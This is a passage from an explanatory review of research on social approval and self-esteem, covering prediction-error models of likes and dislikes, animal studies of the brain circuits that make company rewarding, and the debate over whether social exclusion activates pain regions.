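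### A worked example

A simplified version of the model has one group of strangers and counts a like as 1 and a dislike as 0. Suppose someone has a starting expectation of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.2 and a forgetting factor of 0.8, and receives three likes followed by a dislike.

| Verdict | Expectation beforehand | Prediction error | Running total of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
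| Like | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Like | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Dislike | 0.744 | −0.744 | 0.024 |

Each running total is 0.8 times the previous total, plus the new error. Before the dislike the total stands at 0.96, which fades to 0.768, and subtracting 0.744 leaves 0.024. One dislike has cancelled nearly everything the three likes added. If the baseline is 0.7 and *w*₁ is 0.1, self-esteem goes from 0.796 after the third like to about 0.702. (Scoring dislikes as −1, and starting from the equivalent expectation of 0, would double every error and total, and halving *w*₁ would then give the same self-esteem.)

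Reward, prediction error and felt self-esteem differ in this example. The reward is the like, which is worth 1 every time. The prediction error shrinks from 0.50 to 0.32 as likes become less surprising. Felt self-esteem follows the running total, so it keeps rising while the errors shrink. The experiment can't show whether higher self-esteem is itself a reward that people would work for, because participants could do nothing to earn more likes.

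If the likes never stopped, the running total would peak at about 1.02 after the fourth and fifth, then fall to 0.67 by the tenth and 0.14 by the twentieth. Someone everybody approves of would end up feeling no better than their baseline, and the model doesn't explain why some people's baselines are higher than others'. The model also predicts that fully expected rejection shouldn't hurt, which is hard to reconcile with the studies in which researchers warned Cyberball players that they would be excluded.

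### The competing models

Will and colleagues compared their model with several others, using a score that improves with closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. A version without the bias scored 255 points worse. One in which people knew the true odds from the start and learned nothing scored 1,042 points worse. Another, which included only the like or dislike and left out expectations, also scored worse.

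Another version of the model let the expectation of approval raise self-esteem directly, before any judgement arrived. It fitted the ratings slightly better, but not by enough to justify the extra parameter, and it scored 131 points worse in the model comparison. Earlier gambling experiments had found that people's mood improves as soon as they face a good prospect. Self-esteem in this task apparently doesn't rise until the other person gives an opinion, even when that person comes from a friendly group.

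After the scan, participants also rated their own self-esteem while watching strangers judge somebody else. Their self-esteem followed the judgements only when they were being judged themselves. Will and colleagues take this as evidence that participants weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The argument is only partly convincing, because anyone can guess how they are supposed to feel after a stranger likes them, but not after a stranger likes someone else.

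### Errors and updates in the brain

Prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, in a cluster that extended forward into the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex. Earlier scans by Izuma's group had linked praise to the striatum but had not measured what each person expected. Changes in self-esteem correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which other studies link to the value people place on things.

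These results fit an account in which one region registers the surprise and another revises how much a person values themselves, but they don't establish it. The main analysis entered the prediction error as a single quantity, much of which is whether the verdict was a like. A region that responded to likes regardless of expectations would also correlate with it. A stricter test would be whether activity rises with approval and falls with expected approval, as the self-esteem ratings did.

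The two signals are also hard to tell apart, because in the model the running total changes by the newest error minus whatever has faded from the old total. For the dislike in the example, the error is −0.744 and the change is −0.936. The researchers looked for each signal in a separate analysis, so finding them in different places is weak evidence that the two regions do different jobs.

### People with low self-esteem

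In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem*, Will, Moutoussis and colleagues (2020) repeated the task with 61 people from a community sample of 2,402. Thirty had self-esteem in the bottom tenth of that sample and 31 in the top tenth, and none had a current psychiatric diagnosis. This time the strangers were supposedly deciding whether they wanted to be friends with the participant.

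Both groups received likes half the time. People with low self-esteem predicted likes on 47% of trials and people with high self-esteem on 53%. The gap came mainly from the mildly approving strangers, who gave likes 67% of the time. People with low self-esteem expected likes from 66% of them, compared with 83% for people with high self-esteem. People with low self-esteem also learned more slowly, with a median learning rate of 0.01 against 0.05. They learned how much strangers liked another person as well as the high self-esteem group did, so they had no general difficulty learning about people.

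Their self-esteem was lower throughout (0.62 against 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1) and less steady. Will and colleagues think low self-esteem can be both persistent and unstable because people who have it make too little use of prediction errors when learning what others think of them, and too much when deciding how to feel about themselves. The evidence for slow learning is stronger than the evidence for overreaction. The two groups did not differ significantly in *w*₁, the weight that errors carry, though an exploratory analysis found a correlation of −0.36 between that weight and self-esteem on the day of the scan.

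In simulations where only a quarter of strangers approved, the settings typical of low self-esteem gave lower and more accurate expectations than those typical of high self-esteem.

Two of the main brain results from 2017 were replicated. Prediction errors again correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, and changes in self-esteem again correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, although the peak was about 1.5 centimetres from the earlier one. The striatal signal did not differ between the low and high self-esteem groups, so the slower learners seemed to register prediction errors as well as the others did.

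A result about mental health replicated less well. In 2017, the researchers searched for the combination of model parameters that correlated most strongly with a combination of questionnaire scores, including anxiety, depression and fear of rejection. The strongest correlation was 0.87, and they named the pattern "interpersonal vulnerability". With about twenty measures and only 40 people, this method will produce a high correlation partly by chance. A broadly similar pattern emerged in 2020, with a correlation of 0.79. In 2017, more vulnerable people also showed stronger responses to prediction errors in the anterior insula, a region folded deep in the side of the brain, but this link was absent in 2020.

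### Level of approval or rate of change

Will and colleagues suggest that self-esteem reflects recent changes in a person's standing rather than a running count of acceptance. Low, Hopper and colleagues (2022) develop this idea in *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval* and compare self-esteem to a speedometer. A high reading would mean that approval is growing, whatever its current level.

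Their model also replaces single expectations with beliefs that can be weak or strong. Someone who has received 1 like and 3 dislikes expects a like about a quarter of the time, as does someone who has received 10 likes and 30 dislikes. One more like raises that expectation to 40% for the first person but only to 27% for the second. For self-esteem, the model keeps a second tally of better-than-expected and worse-than-expected verdicts, whose influence fades over time. An S-shaped curve then converts the balance between the two into a self-esteem rating.

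Low and colleagues compared this model with the earlier one in 60 people, including 39 from the 2017 scans, and then in the 61 people from 2020. The belief model performed better in both groups. Most of its average advantage came from large gains in about 10% of people, and for most participants it was only equal to or slightly better than the older model. Adding the S-shaped curve to the older model did not help, so the curve alone can't explain the improvement.

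This comparison supports the claim about weak and strong beliefs more than the claim that self-esteem follows changes in approval, because both models already calculate self-esteem from recent prediction errors. The evidence against the idea that self-esteem tracks the level of approval comes from other comparisons, in which adding a separate effect of expected approval made the model worse.

The strangers' approval rates also stayed fixed throughout the task. A more direct test would raise the share of likes halfway through and then hold it there. If self-esteem tracks changes in approval, it should rise and then sink back as people get used to the new rate, whereas it should stay up if it tracks the level of approval. Buckley, Winkel and Leary's finding that increasing rejection feels worse than constant rejection favours the first account, but their participants received only a short sequence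 of feedback.

### What a good fit does not prove

The computer assigned the verdicts, so they almost certainly caused the changes in people's ratings. The evidence for the equations is weaker. In the 2017 study, the model explained an average of 32% of the variation in a participant's self-esteem ratings, and far less in some people than in others. It did better than the other models tested, but an untested model could do better still.

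Different calculations can also produce nearly the same ratings. For most people in Low and colleagues' study, a model with single expectations and a model with whole distributions of belief fit the ratings about equally well, so the ratings are weak evidence of which calculation the brain performs. The ratings may also partly reflect mood. Will and colleagues told people to keep mood and self-esteem separate, but thought the same prediction errors probably affected both.

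Nor does a good fit explain why approval matters, because the model simply starts by giving a like the value 1.

### Learning from good and bad news

All these models use a single learning rate, so a pleasant surprise changes expectations as much as an unpleasant one of the same size. Low and colleagues tried separate rates for likes and dislikes and found that the extra parameter wasn't justified. Other experiments have found a strong bias towards good news, but they measured how people describe themselves.

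In *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits*, Korn, Fan and colleagues (2014) studied 104 German and Chinese participants in Berlin and Beijing. Groups of five strangers played Monopoly for 75 minutes and then rated one another from 1 to 8 on 80 traits, such as "polite". Later, each person rated themselves, saw a computer-generated rating presented as the average from three of the other players, and eventually rated themselves again.

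People moved 39% of the way towards feedback that was better than their own rating, but only 8% of the way towards feedback that was worse. Someone who rated their politeness at 5 would therefore go up to about 5.8 after seeing a 7, but only down to about 4.8 after seeing a 3. Chinese participants took more notice of feedback overall, but both nationalities gave more weight to good feedback than to bad. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this bias, since people recalled bad feedback about themselves at least as accurately as good.

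People were nearly as biased about another player as about themselves. When they rated the other player, they moved 40% of the way towards better feedback and 14% towards worse. A wish to protect their own self-image would not explain this. Perhaps people are reluctant to think ill of someone they have just spent a pleasant hour with. Everyone in the study received feedback, so it is also possible that ratings rise the second time whatever the feedback, which would look like a bias towards good news.

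Helming, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses*, report the opposite bias. Their 40 participants learned to expect some people to rate them consistently higher than they rated themselves, and others lower. The researchers conclude that expectations changed more for the negative raters, but the difference was slight. Between the early and late trials, expectations fell by 0.27 points on a nine-point scale for negative raters and rose by 0.26 for positive ones. Seventeen of the 40 participants said afterwards that they had doubted the feedback.

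Korn and colleagues asked people what they are like, while Helming and colleagues asked what a particular person would say about them. Someone can learn that a colleague thinks they are lazy without agreeing, which would explain why self-descriptions show a strong bias and predictions of other people's opinions show little or none.

### Likes and the timing of posts

Approval can also change what people do, whether or not it changes how they feel about themselves. The model that Lindström and colleagues fitted to social media posts also uses prediction errors. Each error is the difference between the likes a post receives and a reference level that combines penalties for effort and for waiting. The model uses this error to adjust both the user's estimate of the average rate of likes and how long they wait before posting again.

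Past likes helped predict the time until the next post even after the researchers allowed for the pattern of earlier gaps. Their model also did better than versions that left out effort and than one based on how animals forage. Instagram users with many followers seemed to get less value from each additional like, and people with more followers also reacted less to likes in the meme experiment.

This model doesn't represent self-esteem, and the posting records don't show how users felt. A user might post sooner after a run of likes without feeling better about themselves, or feel crushed by a failed post and keep to the same schedule. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) studied behaviour and feeling separately. Across more than 1.6 million Instagram posts, adolescents were more sensitive to likes than adults. In an experiment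 with 194 people, a drop in likes also lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. Mood is closer to self-esteem than posting speed is, but Will's results suggest that mood and self-esteem follow different rules.

### Control, rank and depression

In Will's task, every judgement was about the participant alone. In everyday life, people often have to work out how much of a good or bad response is due to them, as when a group project gets a poor mark. In *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025) had 67 people play simple games alongside a fictional partner. Each round produced one score, which weighted each player's performance by how much control that player had. At 20% control, for example, the participant's performance determined a fifth of the score.

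When participants knew they had more control, the prediction error from a surprising score changed their view of their own ability more and their view of their partner's ability less. They also sometimes played badly on purpose to see how much the score fell without their help.

The feedback was about performance rather than being liked, but the same principle could apply to approval. That would fit Leary's 1995 experiments, in which exclusion by a random draw did not lower self-esteem. A model of self-esteem could include this by multiplying each prediction error by the fraction of it that the person attributes to themselves.

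Bilgin, Candemir and colleagues (2026), in *Self-esteem instability in major depressive disorder*, also used feedback about performance, this time as a rank. They compared 60 people with depression and 30 without on a dice-counting task. Before each of 24 rounds, participants predicted their rank among 12 competitors, and afterwards they saw a rank unrelated to their performance.

The model applies the usual learning rule to these ranks, with a sensitivity *k* as the learning rate. If someone with a *k* of 0.5 expects to come 4th and hears that they came 8th, they will expect to come 6th next time. Depressed participants had a higher *k* than the others after both good and bad results. Both groups responded more to good results than to bad ones.

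This looks like the reverse of the 2020 finding, in which people with low self-esteem were slow to learn from likes and dislikes. One possible reason is that depressed people's beliefs about whether others like them are more fixed than their beliefs about their skill at counting dice. The samples also differed, since everyone in Bilgin's depressed group was taking antidepressants and nobody in the 2020 study had a current diagnosis.

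Another possible explanation is that the depressed participants simply followed the feedback more closely. After the first round, the computer moved each participant's rank up or down by at most four places at a time, so the latest rank was the best guide to the next and a high *k* was a sensible response. Bilgin and colleagues interpret *k* as a measure of unstable self-esteem, but they measured self-esteem only once, before the task. Among the depressed participants, *k* was unrelated to that measure and to the severity of their depression.

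None of these studies shows whether low self-esteem changes how people learn from approval or whether slow learning keeps self-esteem low. *Longitudinal THRIVE study protocol* (Buimer, König and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that could help answer this. It uses a version of Will's task with 283 young adults who report adversity in childhood. Halfway through, the researchers tell a random half that their personality will bring them rewarding relationships throughout life, and the rest that they will probably end up alone. Participants then learn about new groups of strangers, so the researchers can see whether the forecast changed their learning rates.

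They have not yet reported results, and the two 2009 meta-analyses leave it unclear whether such forecasts change self-esteem. The ratings during the task should show whether these forecasts do. If they don't, similar learning in the two halves of the sample would reveal little about the effects of low self-esteem.

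## What makes company rewarding to other animals

Researchers can activate or silence chosen brain cells in animals and see whether the animals then seek more or less company. This lets them test whether brain activity causes behavior, which scans of people can't do. These experiments have shown that contact with others is rewarding and have traced some of the circuits responsible, but none has shown that animals find it rewarding to be well thought of.

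### Measuring what company is worth

Animals can't rate their feelings, so researchers look at where they go, what they work for and what they give up. In a test of conditioned place preference, an animal repeatedly meets a companion in one compartment and spends time alone in another that looks or feels different. Later it explores both compartments alone. If it spends more time where it used to have company, the company was probably rewarding. *Social Interaction Is Less Rewarding in Adult Female than in Male Mice* (2023) cites an experiment in which 85% of male rats developed this preference. The paper itself reports a weaker effect in female mice than in males.

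Researchers can use the same apparatus to compare company with a drug. In *Dyadic Social Interaction as an Alternative Reward to Cocaine*, Zernig, Kummer and Prast (2013) paired one compartment with cocaine and the other with another rat. Four 15-minute sessions of company were enough to shift rats' preference away from the cocaine side.

Pressing a lever takes effort, so it gives a more direct measure of what an animal will do for company. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a drug infusion and time with another rat. The rats chose company regardless of the drug, its dose, or how high they scored on measures of addiction. The other rat was a former cagemate, according to the review *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse*. Venniro and colleagues also found that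 the preference for company weakened when it came after a delay. Delay also weakens the appeal of rewards such as food.

*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment in which 94% of rats chose sweetened water over cocaine. Many laboratory rats take drugs because nothing better is available, so Venniro's finding that rats chose company over drugs puts company in the same class as other ordinary rewards, but not above them.

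The rats that chose company also craved the drug less later. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, compares them with rats that stopped taking methamphetamine only because the experimenters removed it. On days 1, 15 and 45 of abstinence, each rat had 30 minutes to press the lever that used to deliver the drug. Rats that had lost access pressed more on days 15 and 45 than on day 1, but those that had chosen company did not. Because the rats that chose company also got it, this comparison can't show whether the choice itself mattered.

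In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026), researchers recorded from dopamine cells in rats' midbrains. The cells became active both during body contact with another rat and when the rats sought cocaine. They responded less to cocaine seeking in rats that had spent time with another rat beforehand. Company and drugs therefore seem to compete for some of the same cells.

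### Dopamine cells and a stranger in the cage

Optogenetics is the main tool for testing whether such cells cause social behaviour. Researchers use a virus to put the gene for a light-sensitive protein into one type of brain cell, then implant an optical fibre nearby. Depending on the protein, light either makes the cells fire or silences them. A related method, fibre photometry, uses a protein that glows more brightly when cells are active, so a fibre can record their activity while the animal moves about.

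Gunaydin, Grosenick and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Neural Projection Dynamics Underlying Social Behavior*, used both methods on the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region that supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens. They put an unfamiliar mouse into another mouse's home cage for five minutes. Dopamine cells in the resident's VTA became active when it investigated the stranger, and the larger the response, the sooner the resident returned. A new object produced a response of similar size, but the response mostly peaked as the mouse was backing away, and a larger peak was not followed by a quicker return.

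Mice spent more time investigating a stranger when the researchers made these cells fire in short bursts, and less when the researchers silenced them. Neither change affected interest in a new object. The statistical evidence for each effect was modest, since chance alone would produce differences that large about 3% and 4% of the time. But stimulating only the branches that reach the nucleus accumbens also increased social contact, as did stimulating only the cells that send those branches.

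Dopamine doesn't have this effect everywhere in the brain. Stimulating the branches that run from the VTA to the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, did not increase social contact, and mice learned to avoid the place where they received the stimulation. Human fMRI could easily miss this difference because it can't separate cells by where they send their signals.

These experiments show that the pathway can increase social contact, but not every laboratory has found that it is necessary. In *NAc-VTA circuit underlies emotional stress-induced anxiety-like behavior* (2022), switching the VTA's dopamine cells on or off did not change how much mice interacted. Familiarity may explain some of the disagreement. In *Dopamine control of social novelty preference is constrained by an interpeduncular-tegmentum circuit* (2024), stimulating these cells made mice investigate strangers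 for longer, but not mice they already knew. Gunaydin and colleagues used strangers too, so they may have been studying curiosity about a newcomer more than the pleasure of company.

The benefit of company can depend on familiarity. In *State-dependent reward circuit modulation gates social buffering of stress* (2026), mice that had been physically restrained were slow to respond to a tone that predicted a reward. A short meeting with a familiar partner removed the delay, but a meeting with a stranger did not, even though the mice spent about as long interacting with each. This is a little like Baumeister and Leary's distinction between a lasting relationship and a series of friendly strangers, although sharing a cage doesn't show that one mouse cares about another.

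Time spent together can also be a misleading measure of reward. *Altered Neural Activity in the Mesoaccumbens Pathway Underlies Impaired Social Reward Processing* (2025) reports that rats missing one or both copies of the gene *Shank3* interacted with others at least as much as normal rats did, but their VTA dopamine cells did not show the usual rise in activity. Animals may approach each other out of habit, wariness or interest in a smell, so it helps to test whether they will work for access.

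### Learning to open a door

In *VTA dopamine neuron activity encodes social interaction and promotes reinforcement learning* (2022), Solié, Girard and colleagues taught mice to press a lever that opened a barred door to another mouse. In 15 daily sessions after 10 days of training, the mice pressed more often and ran to the door faster. Another group pressed less during an extinction phase, when pressing no longer brought a reward, then started again when the researchers reinstated the task.

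Early in training, 38% of the recorded dopamine cells became more active when the other mouse was accessible, and 18% became more active at the lever press. After training, 17% did so when the other mouse was accessible and 33% at the lever press. Dopamine cells in Schultz's monkeys had shifted their response in the same way, from juice to the light that predicted it. When the mice pressed the lever but unexpectedly could not reach their companion, activity in their dopamine cells fell below normal between about two and six seconds after the press.

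This drop is good evidence that the cells signal a prediction error rather than salience. The experiment also measured the activity of single cells, which the human scans could not do. However, the mice were predicting access to another animal, while the people in the human task were predicting whether a stranger liked them.

To test whether the signal causes learning, the researchers used light to silence the dopamine cells each time a mouse reached the open door. Control mice went on to press more often over the following two weeks, but on average the mice with silenced cells didn't improve, and 70% of them pressed less. The light itself didn't seem unpleasant, since both groups spent the same amount of time near the door when it was closed.

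Mothers' care for their young depends on similar learning. A newborn mouse pup can reward an adult in this way without having any opinion of the adult. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice*, studied mice learning to retrieve pups and concluded that dopamine cells in the VTA gradually refined the behaviour through reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the paper, *A reinforcement learning algorithm shapes maternal care in mice*, reports that silencing dopamine cells at the moment of contact with a pup greatly slowed this learning.

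### Oxytocin and the voles that bond without its receptor

Calculating a prediction error requires a reward to compare with the expectation. For many years, oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a messenger in the brain, was the leading candidate for the chemical that makes company rewarding. Much of its reputation came from studies of prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. The review *Autism Spectrum Disorders and Drug Addiction* explains that these voles have many oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, and that blocking the receptors with drugs stops the voles from forming pairs.

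Gül Dölen and colleagues (2013) used conditioned place preference to test oxytocin's role in mice. Mice no longer preferred the compartment where they'd had company if a drug blocked oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens. This was surprising, because mice have relatively few of these receptors there. Deleting the receptor gene from cells in the accumbens made no difference, because the important receptors were on serotonin-releasing nerve fibres that come from the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. Deleting the gene from the dorsal raphe abolished the preference, and so did blocking one type of serotonin receptor in the accumbens.

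The experiment therefore supports a sequence in which company triggers the release of oxytocin, oxytocin acts on the serotonin fibres, and serotonin changes the strength of connections in the accumbens. A scan showing only accumbens activity would not reveal these steps. *Attachment Theory* (2026), a review, describes a second route, in which oxytocin activates dopamine cells in the VTA.

In 2023, Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to produce prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor, and the voles still formed pair bonds. The drugs used in earlier studies may have affected other receptors as well, or animals that lack the receptor from conception may develop another way to bond.

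The vole result rules out the idea that social attachment always requires oxytocin to act on its own receptor, and it is a reason not to treat one molecule as the source of social reward. It does not overturn Dölen's result, because learning to prefer a compartment is much simpler than forming a pair bond. Dölen's team also deleted the receptor from particular brain regions, so their conclusion does not depend only on drugs.

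### Company as a need

Food is more rewarding to an animal the hungrier it is. If company is also a need, as Baumeister and Leary proposed for people, it should become more rewarding with time alone and less rewarding after enough contact.

In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* (2016), Matthews, Nieh and colleagues found that isolating mice for 24 hours strengthened the incoming connections of a small group of dopamine cells in the dorsal raphe, but not those of dopamine cells in the VTA. Moving mice to a new cage with companions did not have this effect. When the isolated mice met a young mouse, their dorsal raphe cells responded more than those of group-housed mice.

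Stimulating these cells made mice spend more time near another mouse. But when mice were alone, they wouldn't work for the stimulation, and they avoided the place where they had received it. This suggests that the cells don't produce a social reward. If they did, mice should have liked the stimulation even when alone, as they do when it is applied to the VTA. Silencing the cells made mice less sociable only if they had just been isolated. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the cells produce something like loneliness, an unpleasant state that drives the animal to look for company.

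The unpleasantness and the sociability may depend on different connections. In *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state*, Lee, Matthews and colleagues (2025) stimulated three of the pathways from these cells and found separable effects on behaviour. Stimulating the pathway to the central amygdala, a region involved in reactions to threat, made mice more social.

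*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the need for company, like hunger, has both an "on" signal and an "off" signal. The researchers worked mainly with female mice, because males often fight or try to mate after isolation. The longer sisters were separated, the more time they spent interacting when reunited, although separations beyond five days had no further effect. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. All six strains showed this rebound, but its strength varied greatly between them.

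In the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that controls hunger, thirst and sleep, Liu and colleagues identified two groups of cells with opposite effects:

| | Isolation cells | Reunion cells |
|---|---|---|
| When active | While the mouse is alone | While it is back with others |
| Effect of stimulation on contact | Mice living in a group seek more | Isolated mice seek less |
| Response to a place paired with stimulation | Avoidance | Preference |
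| Effect of silencing after isolation | Weaker rebound | No increase in rebound |

The reunion cells connect directly to the isolation cells, and most of them release a chemical that inhibits other cells. They also connect to the VTA, and dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when the mice met again. Company can therefore end an unpleasant state and start a pleasant one at the same time. The weakest part of this account is that silencing the reunion cells did not prolong the rebound, which it should have done if they provide the "off" signal. Liu and colleagues suggest they may have missed some of the cells, or there may be other "off" signals.

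One way to describe such a need mathematically is to define the reward from contact as the amount by which it reduces the need:

reward = need before contact − need after contact

Suppose an isolated mouse's need for company falls from 8 to 2 during a reunion. Its reward is the size of the drop, 6. A mouse that has been living in a group and starts with a need of 1 can get a reward of at most 1 from the same meeting. The models of likes and self-esteem have no term for need, so in them a like is worth the same after a lonely week as after a party.

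This formula must be incomplete, since mice that live in groups still investigate strangers and find this rewarding. Matthews and colleagues make a similar point about food, which animals eat both to end hunger and because it tastes good.

### What satisfies the need

An animal that seeks company must have some way to detect it. Liu and colleagues separated sister mice with a perforated divider that let them hear and smell each other. After three days, their rebound was as strong as that of mice that had lived entirely alone. Blind mice and mice that couldn't detect certain pheromones showed the normal rebound. But a drug that dulled the sense of touch made the rebound last longer, which suggests that the mice were slower to feel satisfied.

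The researchers then gave mice a choice between a tunnel lined with soft cloth and a bare one. Mice from the most sociable strain preferred the cloth after a day alone, but not while they were living in a group. Running through the cloth tunnel 30 times also reduced their later rebound, while running through the bare tunnel did not, so the touch of cloth can partly satisfy a mouse's need for company. In recordings from individual cells, soft touch inhibited more than 90% of the isolation cells and activated about 35% of the reunion cells.

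This result supports the idea that some social rewards are innate. A detector for touch could evolve much more easily than one for approval. But the mice had all grown up with others, so they could have learned to associate softness with company. A second strain showed no preference for cloth even after longer isolation, so touch may matter less to some mice than to others.

People rely much more on sight and language, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to them. The finding would fit the German study in which people felt better in company but not after online contact. However, people can feel lonely on a crowded train despite plenty of bodily contact.

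### Ten hours alone

In the closest human parallel, Tomova, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared loneliness with hunger by scanning 40 people after ten hours without food or ten hours without any social contact (*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*). After isolation, people felt lonely and said they craved company. The midbrain, where the dopamine cells are, responded to food cues after fasting and to social cues after isolation.

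This selectivity counts against the idea that deprivation just made people more excitable, because that should have raised the response to both kinds of cue. Tomova and colleagues also found that people with stronger midbrain responses reported stronger cravings. But activity in the striatum and cortex differed between craving for food and craving for company, so the two cravings seem to share only part of a system.

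Researchers can't silence these cells in healthy volunteers to see whether the craving disappears, so the evidence of cause has to come from animal experiments, which apply to people only by analogy. Matthews's cells are in the dorsal raphe and Liu's are in the hypothalamus, while Tomova's team measured a different part of the midbrain. A mouse study suggests one way isolation could affect that region. In *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving* (2025), researchers isolated adolescent mice for a week and traced their increased craving for company to oxytocin acting in the VTA. It is still a hypothesis that people have counterparts of Liu's two groups of cells, or any hypothalamic circuit for approval.

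NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses to Social Isolation* (2020), a summary from a US health institute, identifies a vital next question: how much and what kinds of positive interaction would remove the craving caused by isolation. A follow-up could give isolated people either a friendly but uninformative chat or a written compliment from someone they never meet. If the compliment reduced the midbrain response to social cues as much as the chat did, that would suggest approval can satisfy the same need as company.

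### Rank, attention and regard

Some animal experiments come closer to studying approval because they involve an animal's standing or the attention it receives. Matthews and colleagues estimated each mouse's rank within its cage. Stimulating the dorsal raphe cells increased sociability more in dominant mice, and silencing the cells after isolation reduced it more in these mice. The correlations between rank and these effects were strong, at about 0.7 and 0.8, but each came from only 11 mice. The researchers suggest that dominant mice lose more when isolated because they have better experiences in the group, while subordinate mice may feel lonely even in company.

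If so, the cells respond to the quality of an animal's social life as well as to the presence of others, much as loneliness does in people. But a dominant mouse also gets first access to food and wins more fights. It could value its group for those reasons without registering what, if anything, the other mice think of it.

Receiving attention is perhaps the closest a mouse comes to being liked. In mice recorded by Solié and colleagues, making contact with another mouse activated the reward system far more widely than receiving contact. During free meetings, 53% of dopamine cells became more active when contact was mutual, 42% when only the recorded mouse made contact, and 7% when only the other mouse did, although the average across all cells still rose briefly in that last case. However, the other mouse was a stranger, so its attention could have been threatening as easily as welcoming.

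Monkeys live in complex societies and keep close track of one another's rank. In 2005, Deaner and colleagues let male rhesus macaques choose between two targets, one that gave them juice and one that gave them juice and a picture of another monkey. The macaques accepted less juice to see the faces of high-ranking males, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. They therefore valued social information according to rank, even without contact. This does not show that they valued approval, because the monkeys in the pictures could not see them, and watching a powerful male is useful whether or not he approves of the watcher.

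## Does exclusion activate the brain's pain regions?

Mice avoid places where researchers have activated their isolation cells, which suggests that lacking company is unpleasant in its own right. The best-known explanation for why people find rejection unpleasant is that it relies on some of the same brain mechanisms as physical pain. *Does Rejection Hurt?* (Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams, 2003) tested this idea by scanning people's brains while they played Cyberball.

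The main region of interest was the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Earlier studies had linked it to how much pain bothers people, rather than to where they feel it or what kind of pain it is. Some evidence also suggested that the cingulate cortex helps keep animals together. After damage to the cingulate cortex, hamster mothers were worse at keeping their pups nearby, and squirrel monkeys stopped making the cry they normally give when separated from their group.

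### The 2003 experiment

The participants were 13 college students, according to a Scientific American news report at the time. Each believed two other people were playing from scanners elsewhere. In the first scan, participants only watched the other two play, supposedly because a technical fault kept their scanner from connecting. They joined in during the second scan, and in the third they received seven throws and then none of the remaining 45 or so. Afterwards they rated how excluded and distressed they had felt.

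The dACC was more active during exclusion than during play, and the increase was larger in people who reported more distress (a correlation of 0.88, which critics later disputed). The anterior insula, which also responds to pain, was more active too, but its activity did not correlate with distress. People with more activity in an area low on the right side of the prefrontal cortex reported less distress (−0.68) and had less activity in the dACC (−0.81). Eisenberger and colleagues concluded that this area reduces the distress of exclusion by acting on the dACC, though correlations among 13 people can't show which region acts on which.

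In *Why rejection hurts*, Eisenberger and Lieberman (2004) used these findings to develop a theory that physical and social pain share an alarm. A young mammal that loses its caregivers is likely to die, so a signal that made separation distressing would have helped it survive. The pain system already produced such a signal after an injury, and Eisenberger and Lieberman propose that the social attachment system came to use it too. On this view, both kinds of pain involve distress and the urge to make it stop, but they need not be identical. Eisenberger (2015) points out in *Social Pain and the Brain* that people can easily tell a snub from a wound.

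In the 2003 study, the dACC was also more active when people only watched the game than when they played it. This complicates this interpretation, because the people watching knew that nobody was leaving them out. Eisenberger and colleagues suggest that the brain registers the appearance of exclusion whatever the reason for it, which would fit the finding that people feel rejected by computer programs and robots. They also argue from this result that the dACC wasn't just responding to attention, since playing demands more attention than watching.

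But participants also had nothing to do in both conditions, whether they were watching the game or excluded from it. The paper compares each condition with playing but not with the other, so the difference in brain activity could come from playing rather than from exclusion. The researchers didn't ask how people felt after watching, because the question would have spoiled the cover story. They always put exclusion last, because people who had already been excluded might expect it to happen again, but this order means that tiredness or boredom could also have contributed.

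### What later studies found

Many teams have since scanned people playing Cyberball, and four meta-analyses have combined studies of exclusion. Cacioppo and colleagues found no reliable activity in the dACC in 2013. Vijayakumar and colleagues also found none in 2017, either in their main analysis or in a separate analysis of 29 Cyberball studies. Both teams did find activity in the ventral anterior cingulate, which is lower and further forward, and in nearby parts of the frontal lobes.

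Rotge and colleagues found dACC activity in 2015, but they searched only within the anterior cingulate. Even in their analysis, Cyberball activated the dACC less than other ways of making people feel rejected did, and the distress people reported was linked particularly to the ventral part of the anterior cingulate.

The fourth and largest meta-analysis covered 53 Cyberball studies with 1,817 participants. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng (2021), in *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network*, worked from the coordinates that papers usually print, which give the location of the strongest signal in each active area. Since these peaks are only approximate, the method replaces each one with a small cloud of probability around it. The cloud is narrower for larger studies, which locate activity more precisely. At every point in the brain, the method then combines the probabilities from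 all the studies:

combined score = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

If a point's probabilities from three studies are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, its score is about 0.059. The final step compares the scores with those expected if the peaks were scattered at random, and keeps the areas where peaks cluster more than expected by chance.

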